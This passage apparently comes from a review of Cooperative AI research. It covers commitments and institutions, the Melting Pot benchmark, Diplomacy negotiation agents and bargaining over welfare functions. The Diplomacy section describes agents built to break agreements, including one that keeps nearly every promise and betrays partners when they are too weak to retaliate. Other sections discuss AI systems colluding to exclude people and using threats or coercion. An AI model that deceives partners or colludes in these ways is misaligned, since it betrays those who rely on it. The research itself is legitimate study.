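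Their example is a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 1, T = 1.5, S = −0.5 and P = 0. If the row player promises to cooperate no matter what, the column player defects and gets 1.5. If the row player instead binds itself to cooperate if and only if the column player does, the column player gets 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, so it cooperates.

Conditional commitments like this are powerful but hard to make alone. Most of those in use may be agreements such as contracts, which need the consent of several parties. Separate commitments can also combine into a joint one, as in the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact. Each participating US state commits to award its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states do the same. Software and hardware might make new commitments possible. For example, tamper-proof recordings from a car's sensors could show after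 an accident whether the car had behaved as promised.

#### Institutions

An institution, in the paper's broad sense, is a set of rules, norms or shared expectations that shapes the game people play, sometimes by changing the payoffs. Suppose an authority in the same Prisoner's Dilemma fines every defector 0.6 points. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 0.9 points instead of 1.5, which is less than the 1 point for cooperating. Mutual defection earns each player −0.6, so a player facing a defector also does better by cooperating, which earns −0.5. Any fine above 0.5 makes cooperating the better choice in both cases, provided somebody can detect defection and collect the fine.

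Institutions can begin informally. Users of a file-sharing network may refuse to share with people who never share anything, and the network's designers may later write this norm into the software by slowing downloads for people who don't share. Dafoe and colleagues hoped AI could help design such rules, including voting systems and auctions. They also warned that a rule designed by machine learning might work better but be harder to understand, and that people may value a voting system partly for its simplicity.

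### The *Nature* comment

In May 2021, Dafoe and five co-authors published a short comment in *Nature*, "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground". Of the co-authors, Bachrach, Larson and Graepel had also worked on the 2020 paper. The other two were Gillian Hadfield and Eric Horvitz.

The comment was more critical of existing AI research, which it accused of "methodological individualism", a phrase that the University of Waterloo's *Research Spotlight* took up in an interview with Larson. It argued that AI assistants and recommendation algorithms dealt with billions of people every day but had little understanding of humans. It also said that cooperative intelligence was unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research, according to the university's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary*. If so, researchers would have to work on cooperation directly rather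 than wait for more capable systems.

The comment also arranged the subject differently. Rohin Shah, summarising it in the Alignment Newsletter, listed three kinds of cooperation instead of four capabilities:

- **Between AI systems**, as in the card game Hanabi or the board game Diplomacy.
- **Between an AI system and people**, where the system must understand the person it works with and, in larger groups, the group's norms.
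- **Between people, with AI as a tool**, as when machine translation lets people who speak different languages work together.

DeepMind's experiments since 2017 had mostly dealt with cooperation between AI systems. This was one of three subjects in the comment, and the new Cooperative AI Foundation was set to support research on all three.

### The paper and the conflict agenda compared

| | *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* | CLR's conflict agenda |
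|---|---|---|
| Typical games | Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken, threat games and bargaining in the shadow of war |
| Why cooperation fails | Agents lack understanding, communication, commitment or institutions | Agents have private information, cannot make credible promises, or make incompatible commitments |
| Worst outcome in view | Global failures such as nuclear war and pandemics | Threats and conflicts that cause suffering on an astronomical scale |
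| Who is to be helped | The people and machines that could cooperate | Everyone whom conflict between powerful AI systems might harm, above all those who might suffer |
| What research should produce | Agents with cooperative skills, tools and institutions for people, and a shared theory | Technical and governance measures to prevent conflict between transformative AI systems |

Many of these differences reflect emphasis and audience. Researchers at a machine-learning workshop could start work on self-driving cars immediately, whereas extortion between future AI systems was a remote problem for most of them. Both documents draw on program games and the work of Fearon and Powell, and both warn that the ability to commit can be used to make threats as well as promises.

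Their treatment of Chicken shows how differently the two groups could see the same move. Dafoe and colleagues present commitment as a remedy: if one driver credibly commits to driving straight on, the other swerves and nobody is hurt. In Clifton's agenda, this is how a commitment race starts. Both descriptions are correct. The first applies if the second driver learns of the commitment while still free to swerve, and the second if both drivers commit before either finds out. Dafoe and colleagues recognised that there is less risk when commitments come one after another. But a crash in their table leaves each driver only 1 point worse off than if both had swerved, compared with 10 points in Clifton's. (Like Clifton's table, theirs narrowly misses the social dilemma condition 2R > T + S.)

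One substantive difference is that Dafoe and colleagues judged cooperation by the joint welfare of those who take part, while the victims of the threats that worried CLR may not take part. For example, if one AI system threatens to create suffering beings unless another gives up resources, the payoff table includes payoffs only for the two systems, not for the beings.

The groups could also rank the same technique differently. Suppose a bargaining method raises joint welfare by 1 point in each of 9,999 negotiations and lowers it by 5,000 in one, for a net gain of 4,999. If the gains are commercial and the loss is extreme suffering, CLR could reasonably reject the method even if it agreed with every number.

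Finally, Dafoe and colleagues took the agents' preferences as given, while Clifton treated them partly as something to design, for example with surrogate goals.

### Whether cooperative skills make AI safer

Dafoe and colleagues devoted a section of the paper to the harm that better cooperation could do. People who cooperate can hurt those they leave out, as criminals do when they use reputation systems on the dark web. Firms can collude, and some economists and lawyers feared that pricing algorithms would do so without explicit communication. Cooperative skills can also help an agent coerce or deceive others, since an agent that understands others can find their weaknesses, and one that has learned to sound honest can mislead them. Researchers can't simply leave coercion out, because cooperation often depends on it. For example, a contract works partly because both sides accept that they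 will be punished for breaking it.

#### The paper's answer

Against this, Dafoe and colleagues hypothesized that "large and broadly distributed increases in cooperative competence" tend to make the world better off overall. They gave three arguments for this hypothesis.

Cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, so if nearly everyone becomes better at it, the direct gains should often outweigh the harm to outsiders. This argument depends on the improvement being broad, because if only a few firms or governments gained these skills, most people would be outsiders.

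Gains in coercive skill should also tend to cancel out, much as two chess players who train equally hard remain evenly matched. Dafoe and colleagues said this holds best for coercion that only moves wealth from one party to another. For destructive coercion, they appealed to deterrence and noted that leaders with nuclear weapons had become much more careful with each other. But we can't infer from a few decades without nuclear war how close one came. Gains in commitment skill don't necessarily cancel out either, since in Clifton's threat game both sides lose if both have bound themselves in advance.

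The last argument is that history suggests large cooperative groups tend to outdo small parasitic ones, since cells formed organisms and tribes grew into cities and states. This is some evidence that cooperation spreads, but weaker evidence about how the groups that lost out fared.

Dafoe and colleagues treated the hypothesis as a baseline and asked which skills favour cooperation over coercion. Skill in ordinary talk may be fairly safe, because an agent can ignore what others say if listening does it no good. Trusted mediators and hardware that verifies observations help honest parties more than liars. Commitments that need everyone's consent may be safer than those an agent can make alone, because a target is unlikely to consent to being threatened, though two parties can still agree to threaten a third. The paper also suggested building tests of how inclined an AI agent is to coerce others.

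#### Critch's objection

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, examined 29 research directions, including work on cooperation, by whether they would prevent human extinction, and discussed the possible harmful side effects of each. They focused on extinction because it is fairly concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it matters. Dafoe and colleagues cited the report as an agenda from the AI safety community partly about cooperation.

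Critch and Krueger argued that AI could threaten humanity without reaching human-level intelligence. They were concerned with what they called prepotent AI. According to the definition quoted in *Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, such a system would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and humanity could not stop it.

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (November 2020), Critch scored existing research fields out of ten, calling the scores entirely subjective. He gave multi-agent reinforcement learning, the method behind most of DeepMind's work on social dilemmas, a 2 for helpfulness. He expected companies to use it mainly to deploy fleets of fast-interacting machines that might endanger society. He thought the most useful projects would get separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive settings,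 since this could prevent fleets from getting into conflicts that would hurt people. But he saw a risk even in these projects, because machines that cooperate better and faster than people might collude, leave people out and eventually replace them.

Critch's scenario is an instance of the exclusion risk raised in the paper, on the largest possible scale. It does not contradict the hypothesis, because skills that spread among machines but not among people are not broadly distributed. The disagreement is over how likely research is to spread them that way.

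Critch's low mark also applied only to multi-agent reinforcement learning, not to Cooperative AI as a whole. He gave 7 to computational social choice, the use of algorithms to make group decisions, which Dafoe and colleagues discussed under institutions. He gave interpretability 8, partly because institutions may find it easier to cooperate if they can see into each other's AI systems. Multi-agent reinforcement learning itself received a 6 for educational value, because it shows researchers how hard it is to make groups of agents behave well.

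#### Would alignment be enough?

Critch thought that aligning each AI system with its user would not by itself keep humanity safe. In the comments on Critch's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned this. He wrote that if alignment succeeded, AI systems could represent people in markets and democracies, and existing firms and governments could use them. They might also help people negotiate and draft agreements. He asked which dangers would remain that technical research could address.

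Critch replied that strengthening everyone's ability to get what they want does not automatically make society better able to survive. He wanted AI systems that fit into society by being transparent and visibly fair. If they lacked these features, he expected people to fight over what the systems were doing and whom they benefited.

Another commenter, Sammy Martin, defended the study of learning agents in social dilemmas. If researchers found that such agents tend to coordinate in some damaging way, regulators could write a rule against it. Experiments like those DeepMind had published since 2017 could therefore serve as a warning, even if nobody used the agents.

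Critch and Christiano also disagreed about the effect of research on reliability, meaning how well AI systems cope with unfamiliar conditions. Critch assumed that companies release a system once it is reliable enough, so the research mostly brings the release forward. Christiano thought companies weigh reliability against other qualities such as speed, so better techniques would make the released systems more reliable. The same question applies to research on cooperation. If companies wait until their agents cooperate well enough to be profitable, the research may only speed up deployment, but if they would release the agents anyway, it could prevent conflicts among the agents.

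#### Support from CLR and Shah

In *CLR's recent work on multi-agent systems*, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) called making powerful systems more cooperative "robustly valuable" for anyone who wants to influence the long-run future, and named Cooperative AI and ARCHES as agendas with motives other than s-risks. This is compatible with Clifton's earlier warning about CLR's own research, which concerned systems' skill at making commitments rather than how cooperative they are. A system can have that skill without being inclined to use commitments well.

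Shah, who by then worked at DeepMind but was giving his personal views, saw three ways the field could reduce existential risk. AI systems might avoid failed bargains and commitment races, they might be easier to align if they understood people better, and they might help people cooperate on problems such as nuclear war and climate change. He was most hopeful about the third because it left the most room for improvement. He was less sure that multi-agent reinforcement learning was the right way to get AI systems to cooperate with one another. He suggested that it might be better to start from a large language model and use human judgments to train it to cooperate.

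## 2021 to 2023: measuring cooperation with unfamiliar partners

When Dafoe and colleagues called for more cooperative agents, researchers had no standard way to measure how well an agent cooperates. DeepMind's researchers had mostly tested agents in self-play, where agents are paired with the partners they trained with. Agents can do well in these tests through habits that only their partners share. In Cleanup, for example, five agents from different groups might each have learned to leave the cleaning to others, and then no apples would grow.

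Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) illustrated the problem in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* with a company that makes self-driving cars. The company does not know whether its cars will be a small minority among human drivers and rival makes or most of the traffic, so they must be able to cope with both. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) wrote in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* that an agent in this position has to cooperate with strangers who reciprocate, resist exploitation, and adjust to conventions it has never seen.

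### How Melting Pot works

Melting Pot is DeepMind's collection of simulated games, with a fixed procedure for testing agents in them:

1. The researchers pick an environment, which consists of a map, objects and rules. (DeepMind calls it a "substrate".)
2. They train the agents they want to test in this environment, by any method and for as long as they like.
3. They put some of these agents into a game and fill the remaining places with background agents, which DeepMind trained separately and which the tested agents have never met.
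4. The agents play without any further training, and the researchers average the total rewards of the tested agents.

If m of the players are tested agents and Gᵢ is the total reward that player i can expect, the score is

(1/m) · Σ Gᵢ, summed over the m tested agents only.

A scenario is an environment with a particular set of background agents. In some scenarios, the tested agents are the majority and are joined by a few background agents. In others, the tested agents are the minority and may have to learn the background agents' conventions by watching them. The 2021 version also has scenarios without background agents, in which all the players are copies of a single tested agent. These reveal agents that depend on a division of labour. In a game about running two chemical cycles at once, one type of agent did well in self-play but badly when all the players were copies of the same agent,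 because each agent had specialised and relied on others to do the rest.

DeepMind's researchers trained the background agents with special rewards for the behaviour they wanted. One of these agents cleans the water in Cleanup only if others are cleaning. Playing a familiar game with new partners poses a new problem, so the researchers could produce many tests without designing a new game for each. The 2021 version of Melting Pot had 21 environments and about 85 scenarios, with between two and sixteen players. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 50 environments and 250 scenarios, and added full support for games in which players have different roles.

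To compare scenarios, the researchers rescaled the results so that the worst agent scored 0 and the best scored 1. The worst is usually an agent that acts at random, and the best is usually an "exploiter" trained directly on the test scenario. This rescaling can make a poor result look good when the worst agent does very badly. In Coins, agents that grab every coin average about zero, but a random agent scores far lower. If the random agent scored −200 and the best agent 20, a score of zero would become 200/220, or 0.91. Agapiou and colleagues warned that their agents' Coins results looked strong for this reason, although none of the agents had learned to cooperate.

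### How agents trained on group reward fared

Hughes and colleagues argued in 2018 that agents trained on the group's total reward would adapt too closely to one another to cope with strangers. Leibo and colleagues tested this in Melting Pot. They trained agents with three learning algorithms, each in a selfish version and a "prosocial" version that received the group's average reward.

The prosocial agents did worse overall. In Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky, prosocial versions of two of the algorithms matched the selfish versions in self-play but performed closer to random with unfamiliar partners. They had learned to cooperate only with other cooperators, so defectors could exploit them. In Cleanup, however, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random.

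In version 2.0 the prosocial agents again did worse on average, but they did best in Cleanup, Stag Hunt, the Prisoner's Dilemma and two versions of the commons model. The Stag Hunt result was the reverse of the earlier one. The simplest algorithm also rose from last place to first. Agapiou and colleagues thought this was mainly because they had given it a component that helps it handle rewards of very different sizes. They had not tuned each algorithm carefully and did not offer the results as a definitive ranking. If one component can change the order of the algorithms, other technical details may also affect how selfish and prosocial agents compare. The Cleanup results are firmer because they were consistent across both versions.

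### How an agent can score well by exploiting others

Melting Pot's main score ignores what happens to the background agents. Its Prisoner's Dilemma has the payoffs R = 3, T = 4, P = 1 and S = 0. Suppose a tested agent plays ten rounds against one background agent, with each round reduced to a single choice. The following table compares a tested agent that always defects with one that plays tit-for-tat:

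| Background agent | Tested agent always defects: its total, partner's total | Tested agent plays tit-for-tat: its total, partner's total |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 40, 0 | 30, 30 |
| Always defects | 10, 10 | 9, 13 |
| Plays tit-for-tat | 13, 9 | 30, 30 |

Against a partner that always cooperates, the defector scores 40 and the tit-for-tat player 30, but the defector's partner scores 30 points less than the tit-for-tat player's partner. The choice of background agents also affects which tested agent scores higher. When half the partners always cooperate and half always defect, the defector averages 25 and the tit-for-tat player 19.5. If a third of the partners play tit-for-tat, the defector averages 21 and the tit-for-tat player 23.

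The score measures how well an agent does for itself among partners the designers chose, so a high score does not show whether the agent helped those partners or robbed them. A low score may mean that the agent got into damaging fights or gave in to avoid them.

Agapiou and colleagues kept this measure because the alternatives fail in some games. The sum of all players' rewards, for instance, is always zero in a game of pure conflict. Both papers propose secondary measures, including the background agents' average reward and how equal their rewards are, adapted from the 2017 commons model. In the 2021 results, background agents usually earned more when they met prosocial agents, but the prosocial agents themselves scored lower. In Chicken, the background agents earned far more, but their rewards were slightly less equal, probably because not all of them could find a prosocial agent to exploit.

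### Chicken, Bach or Stravinsky and threats

The 2021 version includes both games in which players must settle who gives way. Bach or Stravinsky has the payoffs given earlier. In Chicken, both players get 3 if both give way and 0 if neither does. If only one gives way, that player gets 2 and the other gets 5. These payoffs fail the condition 2R > T + S, since 6 is less than 7. Version 2.0 has two forms of each game, one for a group and one for repeated meetings between two players.

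In these games, players walk around collecting tokens that stand for the possible choices. When one player zaps another, both players' tokens determine the payoffs. A player with nine "hawk" tokens and one "dove" token plays hawk with a weight of 90 per cent. In the 2021 version, the player with the lower payoff then usually leaves the game for 200 of its 1,000 steps. A player who agrees to the other's favourite concert therefore usually loses playing time as well as a point, which makes giving way less attractive than it looks in the payoff table.

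The background agents finish training before the test begins, and often have already settled on a convention. In one scenario, sixteen players plant and eat berries, which ripen fastest if everyone plants the same colour. Four tested agents that prefer red berries join twelve background agents that plant green ones, and can do little except plant green too. This is a good test of whether an agent can recognise and follow a convention, but not of how two parties would agree on one.

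Players in Melting Pot also have private information, because they see only part of the map and cannot see one another's tokens. Unlike the states in Fearon's theory, players in the 2021 version cannot lie about what they know, because it has no games with language. They can mislead one another only through their actions, such as starting to collect one token and then switching to another. Hidden Agenda, a hidden-role game in version 2.0, comes closer to giving players private information about their aims.

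Players can punish one another in several of the games. In the berry game, a player who is zapped once freezes for 25 steps and carries a visible mark. If zapped again soon afterwards, the player loses 10 points and is removed from play for a time, so the first zap can work as a warning. In Territory, players can permanently destroy valuable land and remove rivals until the end of the episode. A player who leaves to invade a neighbour's land gives others a reason to invade its own undefended land, and the fighting can spread until everybody is worse off.

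Of Melting Pot's games, Chicken comes closest to the wars that concerned CLR. But players in the 2021 games can't announce threats or sign binding agreements. Collecting hawk tokens partly commits a player to playing hawk, but it can deter only a player who saw it happen. The payoffs also don't include disasters on the scale that worried CLR. If both players in Chicken play hawk, each scores only 3 points less than under mutual cooperation, not counting the effect of any time out of the game.

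### The 2023 contest and SocialJax

In 2023 the Cooperative AI Foundation held a contest based on Melting Pot at NeurIPS. According to its *Cooperative AI Contest* page, the foundation hoped to build consensus on how to measure cooperation. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 600 people in over 100 teams took part and that several entries beat DeepMind's baseline agents. Clifton and Leibo were among the report's co-authors.

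Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, asked whether the best entries had won by cooperating. They count 23 participating teams, presumably those whose agents reached the evaluation. The final round used 51 scenarios that the teams had not seen. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the skills it demanded, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues used seven of these labels to model an entry's expected score:

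expected score = f₁ × f₂ × … × f₇.

Each factor stands for one skill. If the scenario demands that skill, the factor is the entry's estimated ability at it. Otherwise, the factor is a "base chance" that reflects how well the entry does without such demands. An entry with a base chance of 0.95 would have an expected score of 0.95⁷, or about 0.70, in a scenario with no demands. If the scenario demanded two skills at which the entry's abilities were 0.6 and 0.8, the expected score would be 0.95⁵ × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 0.37.

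The highest-scoring entries stood out for their base chance, while some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and at following conventions. The winning team had hand-written rules for each environment, and Tešić and colleagues suspected that other leading teams had also gained much of their advantage where cooperation made little difference.

The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. The model predicted some entries' scores poorly, and Tešić and colleagues left those entries out of the comparison. Several skills appeared in only a few scenarios. The researchers also dropped every label that was not associated with lower scores, because they expected a demand to make a scenario harder, but a scenario that calls for cooperation can also offer higher rewards. In the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, the organisers compare the rewards of the top twelve teams'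 agents with those of the background agents, and take the differences as a reason to look beyond the main score.

Melting Pot was also hard to use because training agents in it could require more than 1,000 processors. Guo and colleagues based most of SocialJax's nine environments on Melting Pot 2.0 and rewrote them to run on graphics chips, which made training at least 50 times faster. They kept Coins, Cleanup, the Prisoner's Dilemma and three versions of the commons model, but left out both Chicken and Bach or Stravinsky. They also added a measure of behaviour for each environment, such as the amount of water cleaned, or the number of blue mushrooms eaten in a game where eating one rewards only the other players. Researchers can use these measures to identify an agent that helps others but earns little for itself.

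However, SocialJax mainly compares training methods rather than familiar and unfamiliar partners. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) still focuses on unfamiliar partners, but with agents built on language models.

### Broken agreements in Diplomacy

DeepMind's researchers came closest to Fearon's commitment problems in a study of the board game Diplomacy. Seven players compete for control of Europe. They can negotiate before each turn, then all move at once, and nothing in the rules forces them to keep their promises. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game*, started with agents that had learned to play without communicating, first by imitating people and then by reinforcement learning. They added two ways of making agreements for the coming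 turn:

- **Mutual Proposal.** Two agents can agree on peace, which means that neither attacks the other's units or enters its supply centres, the provinces that players need to win. The agreement takes effect if both propose it.
- **Propose-Choose.** Each agent can propose an exact set of moves to each of the others, and then picks one of the proposals that involve it. Two agents have an agreement only if they pick the same one.

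The agents judge an agreement by simulating the next turn with and without it. In Propose-Choose, they rank agreements by applying the Nash rule from Clifton's list to the two sides' chances of winning. Each agent's disagreement point is what it could expect without this partner, including from a deal with somebody else.

When agreements were binding, agents that negotiated won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents under Propose-Choose, and up to 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal. Their advantage grew with the number of other negotiators in the game.

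#### Agents that break their word

Kramár and colleagues then let some agents break their agreements. A "Simple Deviator" makes agreements and ignores them when it moves. A "Conditional Deviator" assumes its partner will keep the agreement and looks for the move that best exploits this. Simple Deviators won more often than honest negotiators, and Conditional Deviators won two or three times as often as honest negotiators.

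The researchers tried two defences. One type of agent refused to negotiate with a deviator for the rest of the game. Another, the "Sanctioning Agent", also tried to make the deviator lose. It chose moves by maximising

Vᵢ − αVⱼ,

where Vᵢ is its own chance of winning, Vⱼ is the deviator's, and α is set to 1. If one move gave the two agents chances of 20 and 15 per cent and another gave them 18 and 5, the Sanctioning Agent would choose the second, since 13 is more than 5. It would give up 2 percentage points to take 10 from the deviator. DeepMind's envious agents had also paid to harm others, but they did so because others were ahead, whether or not anyone had broken a promise.

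Refusing to negotiate greatly reduced the deviators' advantage. Sanctions worked even better. When most players were Sanctioning Agents, Conditional Deviators won much less often than the Sanctioning Agents did. This defence suits Diplomacy because everyone sees every move, so no agent can mistake an honest move for a broken agreement. Clifton had worried that in settings where agents see less, such a mistake could set off a lasting punishment.

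#### A deviator that waits

Finally, Kramár and colleagues designed a deviator to beat the sanctions. It keeps its agreements until the immediate gain from breaking one is large enough and the other players have become too weak to retaliate effectively. The researchers chose both thresholds to maximise its wins against six Sanctioning Agents:

| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| How much more often it won than a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
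| Agreements it kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of its first breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Share of games with a breach that it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |

Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, concluded that sanctioning agents that break promises "helps keep them honest". This is true of nearly all the agreements, but the deviator broke the few others when the other players could do least about it. Its high share of wins after a breach does not by itself show how much the breach helped, since the deviator waited for favourable positions. Still, an agent that keeps 99.8 per cent of its promises may be untrustworthy when its partners most need to trust it.

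In Powell's model of war, a party that will be stronger later poses the same problem, but the other side foresees it and may attack first. The Sanctioning Agents trust a partner until it breaks an agreement, no matter how strong it has become, so the study does not show whether fear of a later betrayal would have led them to fight earlier.

The sanctions were not fully stable either. Punishing a deviator also hurts the punisher, so a Sanctioning Agent that kept learning might stop punishing or begin to break agreements itself. Kramár and colleagues suggested that lasting cooperation might need further support, such as repeated games against the same opponents, reputations or something like courts. They left private information to future research, and their agents did not use the threat of punishment to extort concessions.

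All the agents that used Propose-Choose ranked agreements by the same Nash rule, so they never had to agree on which rule was fair. Researchers from DeepMind and CLR had already studied disagreements over fairness in 2021 by pairing agents trained with different welfare functions.

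## 2021: a joint paper on disagreement over fair outcomes

Two companies that train negotiating agents separately may choose different rules for dividing the gains. Stastny and colleagues studied what happens when such agents meet, and presented their paper at two NeurIPS workshops in 2021, one on Cooperative AI and the other on strategic machine learning.

Five of the paper's six authors had ties to CLR. Clifton, Riché and Lyzhov listed it as their affiliation, Stastny had been an intern there, and CLR had supported Treutlein's work. The sixth was Allan Dafoe, who had moved to DeepMind since leading the work on *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. The paper's question came from Clifton's agenda, and its experiments used methods and games from research on sequential social dilemmas.

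An earlier version, a working draft of March 2021 by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, had no author from DeepMind. *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems* began with an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A board authorises its agent to pay at most $16,000 for a house and cannot meet again for months. If the seller knows this, the buyer gets the house for $16,000. But if the seller is also bound to a price of $19,000, there is no sale. A trained policy can work like the board's instruction. Its designers decide how to weigh their own interests against other people's before the agent meets anyone, so two agents can arrive with incompatible commitments even if nobody meant to threaten anyone.

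### Pure coordination, symmetric bargaining and asymmetric bargaining

Stastny and colleagues define a coordination problem as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria, where the players do badly if they aim for different ones. They illustrate it with three games in which two friends choose between concerts and get 0 each if they choose different ones.

| Game | Both choose Bach | Both choose Stravinsky |
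|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Symmetric Bach or Stravinsky | 3, 2 | 2, 3 |
| Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In pure coordination, the friends only have to find each other, since neither cares where they meet. The other two games are bargaining problems because each friend prefers a different meeting place. A two-player game is symmetric if, for every pair of payoffs (a, b) that the players can reach, they can also reach (b, a). Every welfare function that treats the players impartially accepts a shared coin toss as a solution to the symmetric game. The sum of payoffs is one such function, but it does not require the toss because the total is 5 either way.

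This classification is independent of whether a game is a social dilemma. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is only a social dilemma, Bach or Stravinsky is only a bargaining problem, and Chicken is both. When a game is both, an agent may find it hard to tell whether its partner is cheating or has a different idea of fairness.

### The asymmetric game

Suppose the friends in the asymmetric game use a shared random draw that sends both to Bach with probability p and both to Stravinsky otherwise. The row player averages 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p, and the column player averages p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p. Three of the welfare functions in Clifton's list then give three different answers:

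- **Utilitarian.** The sum is 4 + p, which is largest at p = 1. The friends always go to Bach and get 4 and 1.
- **Egalitarian.** The lower payoff is 2 − p, which is largest at p = 0. They always go to Stravinsky and get 2 each.
- **Nash.** The product is (2 + 2p)(2 − p) = 4 + 2p − 2p², which is largest at p = 1/2. They toss a fair coin and average 3 and 1.5, for a product of 4.5, compared with 4 if they always go to the same concert.

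The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also selects the fair coin, which gives each friend 75 per cent of the most they could get.

Stastny and colleagues use the term *normative disagreement* for cases where designers have trained agents separately on inconsistent welfare functions. Each function rests on a respectable principle, but principle and self-interest are hard to separate here because the row player does best under the utilitarian rule and the column player under the egalitarian one. Either could sincerely defend the rule that favours it.

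Welfare functions can still rule out some demands. In another version of the game, the two equilibria have payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). The column player prefers the second, but no impartial welfare function ranks it above the first. An impartial function must score (1, 11) the same as (11, 1), and both players do better with (15, 10) than with (11, 1). Reasonable designers can therefore disagree over a narrower range of outcomes than designers who want as much as possible.

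### Testing agents that had not trained together

The researchers used four environments: the familiar repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Coin Game, a repeated version of the asymmetric concert game, and the asymmetric bargaining Coin Game. They designed the last to be both a social dilemma and a bargaining problem.

In this last game, two coins at a time appear on a grid. The players can collect a "Cooperation coin" only by stepping on it together, and it is worth more to one of them than to the other. Only the player of the matching colour can collect a "Disagreement coin". The players earn the largest combined reward if they always go for the Cooperation coin. Under a welfare function that also counts equality, the less favoured player can sometimes take a Disagreement coin without being punished.

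Stastny and colleagues trained two kinds of agent. The first, LOLA, tries to influence how its partner learns and has no explicit welfare function. The second is a modified version of approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), which punishes partners that cheat. The modified version lets the designer replace the sum of rewards with any welfare function, and it punishes more harshly, by minimising the partner's reward instead of playing selfishly.

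Some amTFT agents maximised the sum. The rest maximised an inequity-averse function adapted from DeepMind's work on envy and guilt:

w = V₁ + V₂ − β · E|e₁ − e₂|.

Here V₁ and V₂ are the agents' expected total rewards, e₁ and e₂ are the same fading totals as in that work, and β sets the penalty for inequality. In the March draft, Stastny and colleagues said they chose these two functions largely because standard reinforcement learning can maximise them easily.

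They then compared self-play with cross-play, in which an agent meets one from a separate training run. A single welfare function would have been an unfair judge, since the experiment was about agents that follow different ones. They scored each pair of policies π by whichever function in a set W rated it highest:

score(π) = max over w in W of [w(π) − w(π_d)] / [w_max − w(π_d)].

In this formula, π_d is the outcome when cooperation fails and w_max is the highest welfare that any pair of policies can reach. Suppose W contains two welfare functions, the sum of the payoffs and the lower payoff. In the asymmetric concert game, always meeting at Stravinsky scores 4/5 on the sum and 2/2 on the lower payoff, so its overall score is 1. Always meeting at Bach also scores 1, and never meeting scores 0. Any outcome that maximizes either function therefore scores 1, and a low score means the agents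 did badly on both.

### What happened in cross-play

Agents from separate runs usually cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the original Coin Game. In the two bargaining problems, they did slightly worse than in self-play when they followed the same welfare function, and much worse when they followed different ones.

The March draft gives exact payoffs for the repeated concert game, averaged over 40 training runs or pairings. The row player's payoff comes first:

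| Agents | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | 2.69, 1.34 | 1.30, 0.70 |
| amTFT, both maximise the sum | 3.97, 1.01 | 3.87, 0.97 |
| amTFT, both inequity-averse | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.00, 2.00 |
| amTFT, one of each | | 0.00, 0.00 |

When one amTFT agent maximised the sum of their payoffs and the other was inequity-averse, they never met at a concert, because each kept going to the one that scored highest under its own welfare function.

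The LOLA results are more surprising, because nobody had given these agents different values. In self-play, nearly every pair settled close to always choosing Bach, always choosing Stravinsky, or taking turns, depending on chance in training. When paired, LOLA agents from different runs often failed to coordinate. They earned less than two players would by each tossing their own coin every round, which gives average payoffs of 1.5 and 0.75. Designers can therefore create incompatible agents without choosing a standard of fairness.

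The evidence from the asymmetric bargaining Coin Game is weaker for LOLA. Almost all the LOLA agents learned roughly egalitarian behaviour. The researchers labelled those whose behaviour came slightly closer to maximising the total payoff "utilitarian", and pairing agents with different labels caused little extra failure. They also discarded some training runs, such as those in the concert game where amTFT agents that were supposed to maximise the total payoff had learned to meet at Stravinsky. This made the comparison of welfare functions cleaner, but in practice a designer may not get an agent that follows the function they chose.

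### Agents with more than one welfare function

The amTFT agents failed in two ways. In the concert game, an agent did not treat its partner's choice as cheating, because the partner gained nothing by it. The agent could respond only to cheating, so it carried on as before. In the asymmetric bargaining Coin Game, an agent could mistake its partner's pursuit of equality for cheating and punish the partner.

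Stastny and colleagues proposed *norm-adaptive* agents. By a norm they mean a way of behaving, a rule for detecting departures from it, and a punishment for those departures. A norm-adaptive agent can switch between norms depending on what has happened so far. Their version, amTFT(W), holds a set W of welfare functions and plays as follows:

1. It picks a function from its set and follows the policy that maximises it.
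2. If its partner departs from this policy, it checks whether the partner is following another welfare function.
3. If so, it picks again from its own set, and does not punish.
4. If the partner's behaviour looks like cheating, it punishes as before.

If both agents accept the same two functions and pick at random whenever they clash, they match on half their attempts. With ten functions, they would match on one attempt in ten, so Stastny and colleagues suggested favouring the functions that the partner is more likely to use. The method also works only if the interaction is long enough for several attempts.

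Letting agents choose from sets of acceptable welfare functions does not help if the sets have no function in common. For example, an agent that accepts only the sum of payoffs still fails to cooperate with one that accepts only the inequity-averse function. In the concert game, cooperation broke down only when the sets did not overlap.

The results in the asymmetric bargaining Coin Game are less tidy. These are the average cross-play scores:

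| | Second agent: sum only | Second agent: inequity-averse only | Second agent: both |
|---|---|---|---|
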